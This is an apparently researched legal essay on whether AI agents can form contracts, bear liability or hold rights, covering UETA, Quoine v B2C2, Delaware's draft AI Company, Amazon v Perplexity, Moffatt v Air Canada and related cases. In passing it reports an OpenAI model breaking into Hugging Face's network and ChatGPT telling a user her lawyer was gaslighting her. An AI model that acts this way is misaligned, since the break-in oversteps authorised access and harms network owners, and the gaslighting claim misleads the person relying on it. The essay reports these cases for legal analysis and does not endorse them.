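Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute for electronic business. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with a human being. The parties are the people or companies using the programs, and ordinary contract law determines the terms. This legislation closed off an argument a campaigner might make, that no human has agreed to anything when two programs trade with each other, so there is no contract unless the programs are persons.

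In their official comment, the drafters treat a program as a tool without a will of its own. But they recognize that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they leave courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. This could help a future litigant a little, though a wider reading of the term would bring more capable systems under the same rule and still make their users the parties.

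The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers interstate and foreign commerce. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. This condition assumes that the person bound is always someone other than the software.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template that has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The fan company could use this rule against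 its regular supplier, but probably not against a new one.

These rules leave a campaign without its most obvious claimant. To persuade a court that AI systems must be parties to contracts, a lawyer needs a claimant who has no remedy under existing law, and a supplier that can sue the fan company already has one. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, borrows the term "orphan AI" from researchers at Google DeepMind for a system whose principal has disappeared. A supplier that had dealt with such a system would be a better claimant, because it would have no user to sue. But a court could still look for whoever started the system or took the profits. If it found nobody, declaring the software a party would help the supplier only if the software had money.

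### Whose knowledge counts

The rule on mistakes depends on what the other side knew, so it is awkward to apply when the other side is also a program. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, and the program that posted most of the exchange's prices stopped working. With few other offers left, the exchange's software treated two customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

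That price came from B2C2's program, which was set to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each when it lacked enough market data to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what they were worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake.

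No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and believed that such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

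The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 in advance, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. But nobody chooses in advance the price a modern AI agent will propose after reading a supplier's emails. A court might look instead to the person who gave the agent its instructions, adopt Lord Mance's test, or ask what information the agent had. Even that last approach would not make the agent a party. Companies are already held responsible for what their employees know, and a court could treat information held by a company's software the same way.

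### Leaving a company to software

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a way to give software most of a contracting party's powers without going to court. His proposal uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that the type of company matters because American law requires the managers of corporations to be natural persons but lets other legal persons manage other kinds of firms. An AI system is neither a natural person nor a legal person, so Bayern's proposal does not appoint it to any position.

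In Bayern's scheme, a person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement (the contract that sets the company's internal rules) requiring the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the program in control of a company that still owns its bank account and can make contracts. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a fixed period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can sometimes override this rule, or that two such companies could own each other so that each always has a member.

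The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that judges would read laws written for human owners as allowing a company with no human owners. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought that agentic AI probably couldn't be used to start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, Government Technology reported. Her objection doesn't rule out Bayern's scheme, in which a person starts the company and then leaves.

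Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that the scheme might work but thought it dangerous. In Brensing's summary, LoPucki worried that such companies would help people evade responsibility, assist illegal business and weaken democratic control. Brensing thinks laws requiring companies to report their human owners have partly met these concerns. That view is now hard to defend for the United States, because the Treasury exempted companies formed there from the federal reporting rule in March 2025.

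No court is known to have ruled on Bayern's scheme. As long as such a company pays its bills, nobody has much reason to ask whether it validly exists. The most likely challenger is an unpaid creditor seeking payment from the person who set it up. A judge would then decide the question in the kind of case least favourable to the software.

Brensing, who runs a project on rights for advanced AI, would keep humans in control of a holding company that carries the ultimate liability. AI systems would act through operating companies below it, each restricted to a stated purpose. A pilot using EU limited companies is under development. If it goes ahead, it could show whether registries, banks and suppliers will deal with such companies, but it wouldn't show that an AI system can be a party to a contract, since the operating company would sign the contracts.

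### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal would write a similar arrangement into law. It grew out of a "sandbox", a supervised scheme in which businesses can test something new while the state waives some of its rules. According to Delaware News (2025), the state intended the sandbox for fields including healthcare, financial services and corporate governance. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and has not yet been introduced.

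Only an existing Delaware business could apply to join. It would have to describe the test and its risks, list the laws it wants the state to waive, and swear that it can terminate the AI agent. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court, would normally decide within 30 days, and nobody could appeal. A successful applicant would form an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and become its sole member. One AIC could not be the member of another, and an AIC without a member would dissolve. Together, these rules would prevent the use of both of Bayern's devices for this kind of company.

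The company would be the legal person, with power to do what its stated purpose requires. The AI would be its manager and "an agent of the AIC", with authority to make contracts for it. The draft extends the word "person" to an AI agent, but only where the word refers to the manager. The AI would own nothing. The operating agreement would bind the AI, but only the company and the member could enforce it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that the company could sue "at the agent's direction". That is hard to reconcile with the draft, which lets only the member bring a lawsuit in the company's name.

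The draft treats knowledge differently from *Quoine*. A court would presume that both the AI agent and the company know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the motor supplier were an AIC and its agent could work out from past orders that 10,000 was a mistake, a court would presume that the supplier knew, whatever its programmers had in mind. An agent trained on much of the internet can derive many facts, so the presumption could be very broad.

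The member would have to put in enough cash at the start to make the company "adequately capitalized". The company would need to be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold at least a minimum amount of cash, and have assets worth more than its liabilities and that minimum combined. The draft leaves the secretary of state to set the minimum. If it were $50,000, a company with liabilities of $200,000 would need assets of more than $250,000, including at least $50,000 in cash.

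The AI agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the member would have to keep the records for at least two years after the test. Before dealing with anyone, the company would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test ends and where to complain. The company could test its product only with other businesses and organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals.

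The secretary of state, or someone the secretary appoints, could immediately suspend a test and order the company dissolved. Either could do so on reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law or was about to, or for conduct harmful to the state's interests. The member could appeal to the committee but not to a court. Each test would have to finish within 24 months, the sandbox would last 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it.

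### Disputes that would test the draft

Whether an unauthorised contract binds an AIC would depend partly on the AIC's stated purpose. Suppose the fan company had set up an AIC to buy its motors. The order for 10,000 falls within that purpose, so the AIC would owe $200,000, subject to the usual rules on mistake. The result would be less certain if the AI agent spent the money on cryptocurrency instead. The AIC's powers cover only its stated purpose, and the draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in the AIC's public filings, so the seller might have no contract. English judges adopted a similar rule for companies in 1875, and later statutes largely abolished it because it hurt people who had never read the company's papers.

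The court might have to decide whether an AI agent can have apparent authority. Campaigners would cite a ruling that it can, but the ruling would do little to show that an AI agent can itself be a party to a contract. Authority is a power to change someone else's legal position, and the law has long allowed children to exercise it for adults, who are bound by the result.

A second dispute could arise if another state refused to recognise the company. American states normally recognise each other's companies and apply the home state's law on whether the owners are liable for the debts. Businesses that deal with an AIC after receiving its disclosures would also have agreed to litigate only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court. A challenge elsewhere would more probably come from someone who had not dealt with the company, such as a Maryland resident injured by its delivery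 robot. A Maryland judge might refuse to honour the owners' liability shield on grounds of public policy. In a state that prohibits AI personhood, the claimant could also argue that Delaware had evaded the ban. The company would reply that the ban is irrelevant because the AI is only its manager. The difference between the company and the AI would matter most in this dispute, and the claimant could quote the draft's definition of "person" to challenge it.

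The third case would be a claim against the founder. Under the draft, the member is not liable for the company's debts merely because it owns the company. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. If the company lacked adequate capital when it acted, a creditor could also argue that the company was only the member's instrument. The member stays liable for its own conduct, which might include carelessness in training the AI. The member of any company in the sandbox would itself be a business, so the limited liability of both the AIC and its parent would usually protect a human founder.

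Another clause could undo much of the protection. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce this duty. A company that owes $200,000 and can't pay is not adequately capitalised. Read literally, the clause would let the supplier make the member add enough money to cover the debt. The member would cite a different clause, under which it is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is a member. A judge would have to decide which clause prevails.

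Experts have read the shield in opposite ways. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes about business law, questions whether the company would give owners the intended protection. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield is too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*. The draft's wording partly supports both readings, and the sponsors could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether the duty to add money has a limit.

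### The sponsors and the critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity makes an autonomous system traceable and gives victims "a defined target" for their claims. They expect AI agents to trade regardless of what legislators do, and fear that if American law does not accommodate them, the business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told its members that AI agents are already making transactions and that no clear party is accountable when things go wrong.

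Callahan's claim is too strong for ordinary contracts, because the law already holds the user to them. Traceability is a better argument for the scheme, because a supplier that receives an AIC's disclosures knows whom it is dealing with and where to sue, and the log could settle a dispute about what the agent did. But the scheme is voluntary, and people who want to hide behind an AI agent won't apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. Also, mainly officials would see the records, since the draft exempts what companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law.

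John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that businesses would accept this supervision for the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Critics object to this incentive. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies could do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania has called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state wants to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Hoffman's first criticism fits contracts well, because a business can already let an AI agent buy and sell through an ordinary LLC.

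Some of the people behind the draft could gain from it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the scheme promoted it with the founder of a firm that helped to design it. John Nay's firm, Norm Ai, sells AI compliance software, which companies in the sandbox might well need. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it is paying Norm Ai. The state also has an interest, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". None of this shows that the draft is bad, but it is a reason for someone with less at stake than the secretary of state to set the capital requirement.

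The Delaware AI Commission lists Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, as a member of its sandbox subcommittee, and the chief justice would help choose the companies. Disputes over an AIC's contracts would go first to the Court of Chancery and then to the Supreme Court, which the chief justice leads. A party challenging the scheme could reasonably ask both judges to recuse themselves.

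WHYY expects legislators to take up the draft when they return in January 2027. Because it would tax each company $1,000 a year, it needs the votes of three fifths of the members of both houses. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

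## Asking for AI systems to be held liable

Because an AI system owns nothing, a victim who won a judgment against it could not collect any money. The company that built or used the system could gain a great deal if the ruling meant it no longer had to pay. A defendant is therefore more likely than a victim to ask a court to hold an AI system liable.

A victim might want an AI system to be held liable if the law had made its owner set money aside for it. The victim could claim that money even if the owner went bankrupt, because the owner's other creditors could not. If the system were liable alongside the owner, the victim would lose nothing, but would benefit only if the system had money.

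### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

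According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline had not quite argued that itself. As worded, its argument would also have freed it from answering for its human staff, which no employer can expect.

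Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

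The case was a weak test of the defence because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company would probably argue that it had taken reasonable care, which, if true, defeats a negligence claim regardless of what the chatbot is.

The developer in the Hangzhou case won in roughly that way. The company had never agreed to the chatbot's promise of money, so the court then considered whether it was at fault for the false information given to Liang, the user. Because the court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, Liang had to prove fault. The judges found that the developer had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and that Liang had not shown any loss. Neither side appealed. Denying that an AI system is a legal person thus directs the court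 to a person whose conduct it can judge, but doesn't guarantee that a victim will be paid.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

That person can be the user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site, tried to block it, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set that order aside on 4 August.

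The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith took the word to mean a person, and concluded that Perplexity's Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes passages in which he relied on a dictionary and on a statutory definition that lists individuals, corporations and other associations. That definition comes from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code. It states what "whoever" includes, so there is some room to argue that the list is incomplete. But Amazon blamed Perplexity and Perplexity pointed to its users, so neither had any reason to argue that the Assistant was a person.

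The court then had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The US Supreme Court had held in 2021 that "access" means entering a computer system. The panel decided that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity's instructions alone do not amount to entry. The panel said the clearest description of the system came from EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity.

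Two further considerations favoured Perplexity. The CFAA is a criminal statute, so judges resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) also explains that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have committed a crime by helping it.

The panel limited its holding. Judge Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one entering. A footnote preserved Amazon's power to set terms of service for its own customers, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reads as leaving contract claims available. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence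 so far.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, complaining that site owners had lost some of their power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

The finding that the Assistant is a tool helped the AI company, because someone else was using it. In a comment on McCarthy's account, Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the users, whom Amazon might now pursue. The finding also lets a company influence who is responsible by how it builds its product. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit.

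Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that many agents now run on their providers' computers, so the same shopping errand could be lawful or criminal depending on which machine runs the software. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider would share the user's permission to enter a site unless the site owner showed that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes. This is a better test of responsibility than the location of a server, though the site owner would often have to sue to find out what the user had asked for.

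### When the law requires a state of mind

Claims that depend on what the defendant knew or intended are harder to bring when software did the act. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false reports that he had faced accusations of rape. Google does not contend that the statements are true. But both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Because Google is an organisation, he must prove this about the people there who were responsible for the publication. There may be no such people if a model wrote the statements and nobody at the company read them.

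Starbuck answers that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on 24 July, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the claim. A claim in Delaware only has to be possible at this stage, and she thought it possible that the letters had listed the same falsehoods and had reached the people who police the tools' output, and that those people had done nothing.

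Starbuck also says that Google's AI told him it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he had probably manipulated the chatbot into saying so. Judge Adams would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that the system could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. For the moment, she accepted its statement as possible evidence of what people at Google had done, not as a defendant's confession. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not have to decide that.

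OpenAI won a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in May 2025. After both sides had gathered evidence, the plaintiff had nothing to show that anyone at the company could have known the particular output would be false. The difference suggests that complaining to the company can help victims, because if it then fails to correct the error, they may be able to show that a person there knew about it.

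If the law treated a chatbot as capable of malice, a public figure could win a defamation case without proving that a person knew the statement was false, but only against the chatbot. Attributing the software's knowledge to the company would be more useful. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies shows that a legislature can do this without making the software a legal person.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and that they all rejected him, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The federal discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and Workday was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, allowed the claim that Workday was the employers' agent because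 they had handed over to it the traditional job of screening applicants. The alleged agent is the company, which can pay damages, rather than its software. In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 as well. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

OpenAI has used ChatGPT's lack of personhood as a defence. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life and later regretted it. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, recounts that she showed ChatGPT her lawyer's emails and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help, filing 21 motions. Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the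 case, writing in its filing that "ChatGPT is not a person" (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). No ruling on that request is known as of early December 2026.

The argument has some force. The Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* points out that the Illinois statutes on practising law refer to a "person". If only a person can break the rule and the software did the drafting, perhaps nobody broke it. But OpenAI is a legal person, and the court will have to decide whether ChatGPT's actions count as OpenAI practising law. Eran Kahana would avoid that question by treating the failure as a design problem. He argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) that OpenAI built a system that did not stop at general legal information. On that view, Nippon Life should complain about a badly designed product. Declaring ChatGPT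 a person might make the licensing statute apply to it, but Nippon Life would still have to collect from OpenAI.

### The responsibility gap and the electronic person

All these plaintiffs could find a company to sue, but the usual argument for making AI systems liable starts from cases where no person seems responsible for the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways its maker could not foresee and its user could not control. If it would be unfair to blame either of them, the remaining options are to blame the machine or to blame nobody.

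The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026 comes close to being an example of a gap in liability. The CFAA requires a person who intentionally gains access. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading the model is not a person, and if nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, perhaps nobody violated that part of the statute. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence, which requires carelessness, not intent. The gap is mostly in criminal punishment, and it is hard to see what convicting the model would achieve.

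The European Parliament adopted a version of the gap argument in its February 2017 resolution, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons", could be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The same paragraph listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund might have limited liability, which would have benefited them as defendants. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018.

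One advantage of making AI systems liable is that victims would have a single defendant. When Amazon sued a developer, a court said that the users had done the act. An injured person with little money might not be able to afford a second lawsuit after suing the wrong party. If the system itself were liable and properly funded, the victim could sue it and leave the developer, the operator and the user to argue among themselves. But a legislature can get the same result by requiring one of those three to pay the victim first and letting it recover a share from the others.

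### Three existing remedies

Strict liability makes a person pay for harm without proof of fault. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable even if the keeper was careful and the attack was unexpected. The responsibility gap matters much less under such a rule because a court can award the victim compensation without finding anyone blameworthy. Critics can fairly say that the rule is hard on a user who did nothing wrong, but the user chose to run the system and profits from it, while the victim usually did neither. A more serious weakness is that a strictly liable owner may have no money to compensate the victim.

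Product liability makes the producer pay without proof of fault, but the victim must prove that the product was defective, which is difficult when nobody can say exactly why a model acted as it did. It is also unclear what counts as a defect in a system that people expect to make some mistakes. Product liability also applies only if software counts as a product, and the Hangzhou court declined to treat a chatbot as one.

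Compulsory insurance compensates victims when whoever is liable cannot pay. If a driver with no savings causes a million-dollar injury, the insurer pays. Many countries also have funds, financed by insurers, for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund could pay the victims of AI systems whose owners have vanished. Countries set up these arrangements without making cars legal persons.

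The European Union ended up with only part of this protection. In October 2020 the Parliament dropped electronic personhood, saying that AI systems did not need legal personality, and proposed strict liability with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission did not adopt that plan, and in 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement of fault but helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

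A revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and it is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. Courts may presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare. A European in Moffatt's position would still need to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law.

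### One business divided into 40

If AI systems became legal persons that victims could sue, their owners would have reasons to keep them short of money. In a hypothetical example, an owner runs 40 warehouses, each managed by an AI system that is a legal person with $250,000 and no insurance. The owner has a liability shield, so victims can collect only from the system that harmed them. If one system causes a fire that does $10 million of damage, the victims can recover at most $250,000.

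The victims collect $250,000, or 2.5 cents on the dollar. The other 39 entities carry on trading and hold $9.75 million between them, the same amount that goes unpaid. If a single company had owned all 40 warehouses and held the same $10 million, the victims would have recovered everything.

Owners were dividing businesses in this way long before AI. In 1966 New York's highest court considered the case of a man who held his taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court ruled that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to hold him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities would make the problem worse because they cost almost nothing to create. In the abstract given in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Zucca uses an economic model that treats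 personhood as a grant of limited liability, and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care.

The shield affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose that each warehouse has a 2% chance of such a fire each year, and that a $100,000 inspection would remove that risk. The inspection would prevent an average of $200,000 of damage a year, so a company with $10 million at stake would buy it. An owner who can lose only $250,000 would save an average of just $5,000 a year, and would not buy it unless it worried about its reputation or its own stock.

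Raising the capital requirement for each entity helps less than it seems to. Zucca finds that putting even a few units of the business in each entity preserves most of the liability shield. If the owner put four warehouses in each entity, there would be ten entities with $1 million each, and $9 million of the damage would still go unpaid.

Zucca's second point is that if all 40 systems run on the same AI model, one defect could start 40 fires at once. The damage would be $400 million, while all the entities together would hold $10 million. Insurers usually rely on most customers having a good year when a few have a bad one, and a shared defect removes that protection. The developer, not the owner, can repair the model, but Zucca argues that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

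Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors, passing on most of the risk. Regulators commonly make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk, so that they have some reason to check the loans. Five percent of the $390 million that the warehouse entities cannot pay would be $19.5 million. Suppose the defect has a 0.4% chance of causing the fires in a given year and would cost $1 million to fix. The fix would prevent an average of $1.6 million of damage, but a developer that bears 5% of the unpaid loss would save only $78,000 on average, so it has little reason to pay for the fix. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss the entities cannot pay, or the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

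### Capital and insurance rules

The rules below would change what the victims in this example collect.

| Rule | One fire, $10 million of damage | Shared defect, $400 million of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Each entity answers only with its own $250,000 | $250,000 | $10 million |
| All 40 entities answer for one another | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each entity must carry $10 million of insurance | $10 million | $400 million, if the insurers can pay |
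| Developer is liable for model defects and must hold capital | Up to $10 million, if the model was defective | Up to $400 million, depending on the capital |

Making entities under common control liable for one another removes the benefit of dividing the business. It does little about a shared defect, because the owner's combined money is far too small to cover the claims. Compulsory insurance could deal with both problems if the law sets the minimum cover by the harm an entity could do rather than by its bank balance. Lower premiums for inspected warehouses would also give the owner a reason to inspect. But an insurer facing 40 claims at once might refuse to cover shared defects, and then the state or a fund would have to take the risk. Of these rules, only developer liability puts the cost directly on the party able to repair the model. It fails if the developer also has no money, so Zucca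 adds the capital requirement.

How regulators calculate that capital also matters. European insurance rules aim for enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but one in 200. The defect in the example would strike once in 250 years on average, so a rule based only on that threshold might require no capital for it. Fixing the defect would then not reduce the developer's capital requirement. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

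A judge deciding a suit over one fire could not impose most of these rules. If the court held the AI system liable instead of its owner, the owner would immediately be shielded from liability, and victims would have to wait for a legislature to provide the money.

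## Asking for rights: free speech and an AI's own interests

People use the phrase "AI rights" for two claims. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss its governor. A company that makes a chatbot could sue, arguing that the ban violates its own freedom of speech or its customers' freedom to read the answers. The rights in that lawsuit belong to the company and its customers, and the chatbot is only the medium. Someone could instead sue on the chatbot's behalf, arguing that the ban wrongs the chatbot itself. To accept that argument, a judge would have to accept that a chatbot can hold rights. American judges have considered several claims by companies since 2025, but no court is known to have upheld a claim made on an AI system's own behalf.

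### Speakers and listeners

The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, but it can also apply in private lawsuits, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for their words is using the state's power against speech.

A speaker's right protects whoever expresses something, and it also covers choices about what to leave out, such as an editor's decision not to print a reader's letter. A listener's right protects people who want to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule under which the post office held back Communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court did so because the rule burdened the American addressees. The foreign publishers had no First Amendment rights, and the ruling did not give them any.

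This difference matters for AI because nobody at the company writes or reads a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. A company that relies on a speaker's right has to show that the reply expresses something the company chose. If it relies on its users' right to listen, it must instead show that the reply counts as speech and that it is allowed to assert their rights in court.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

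Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. Her claims included negligence and product liability.

In January 2025 the company asked Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge, to dismiss the case. It argued that the conversations were speech and fell into no unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains. Courts had often dismissed claims that a film, game or song led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes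 that phrase from the company's reply brief. Garcia wanted an order changing how the chatbots worked, so the outcome could have affected millions of other conversations.

Judge Conway ruled in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But she was not persuaded that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that the Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and other devices, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind most chatbots.) She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether any human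 being makes an expressive choice when a social media platform leaves it to an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts.

Judge Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at this stage, which left the question open. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the words "at this stage" and thinks she was uncomfortable with the question. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was a mistake because the chatbots comment, answer and ask questions in words. On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged her not to dismiss such a novel case before anyone had gathered evidence.

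The ruling is easier to defend as a refusal to decide early than as a view about speech. A reader can get ideas from a chatbot's answer as easily as from a leaflet, and *Lamont* suggests that the reader's right does not depend on the author's. But people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and Garcia argued that speech requires an intention to express something. No appeals court has decided whether text produced without that intention counts as speech.

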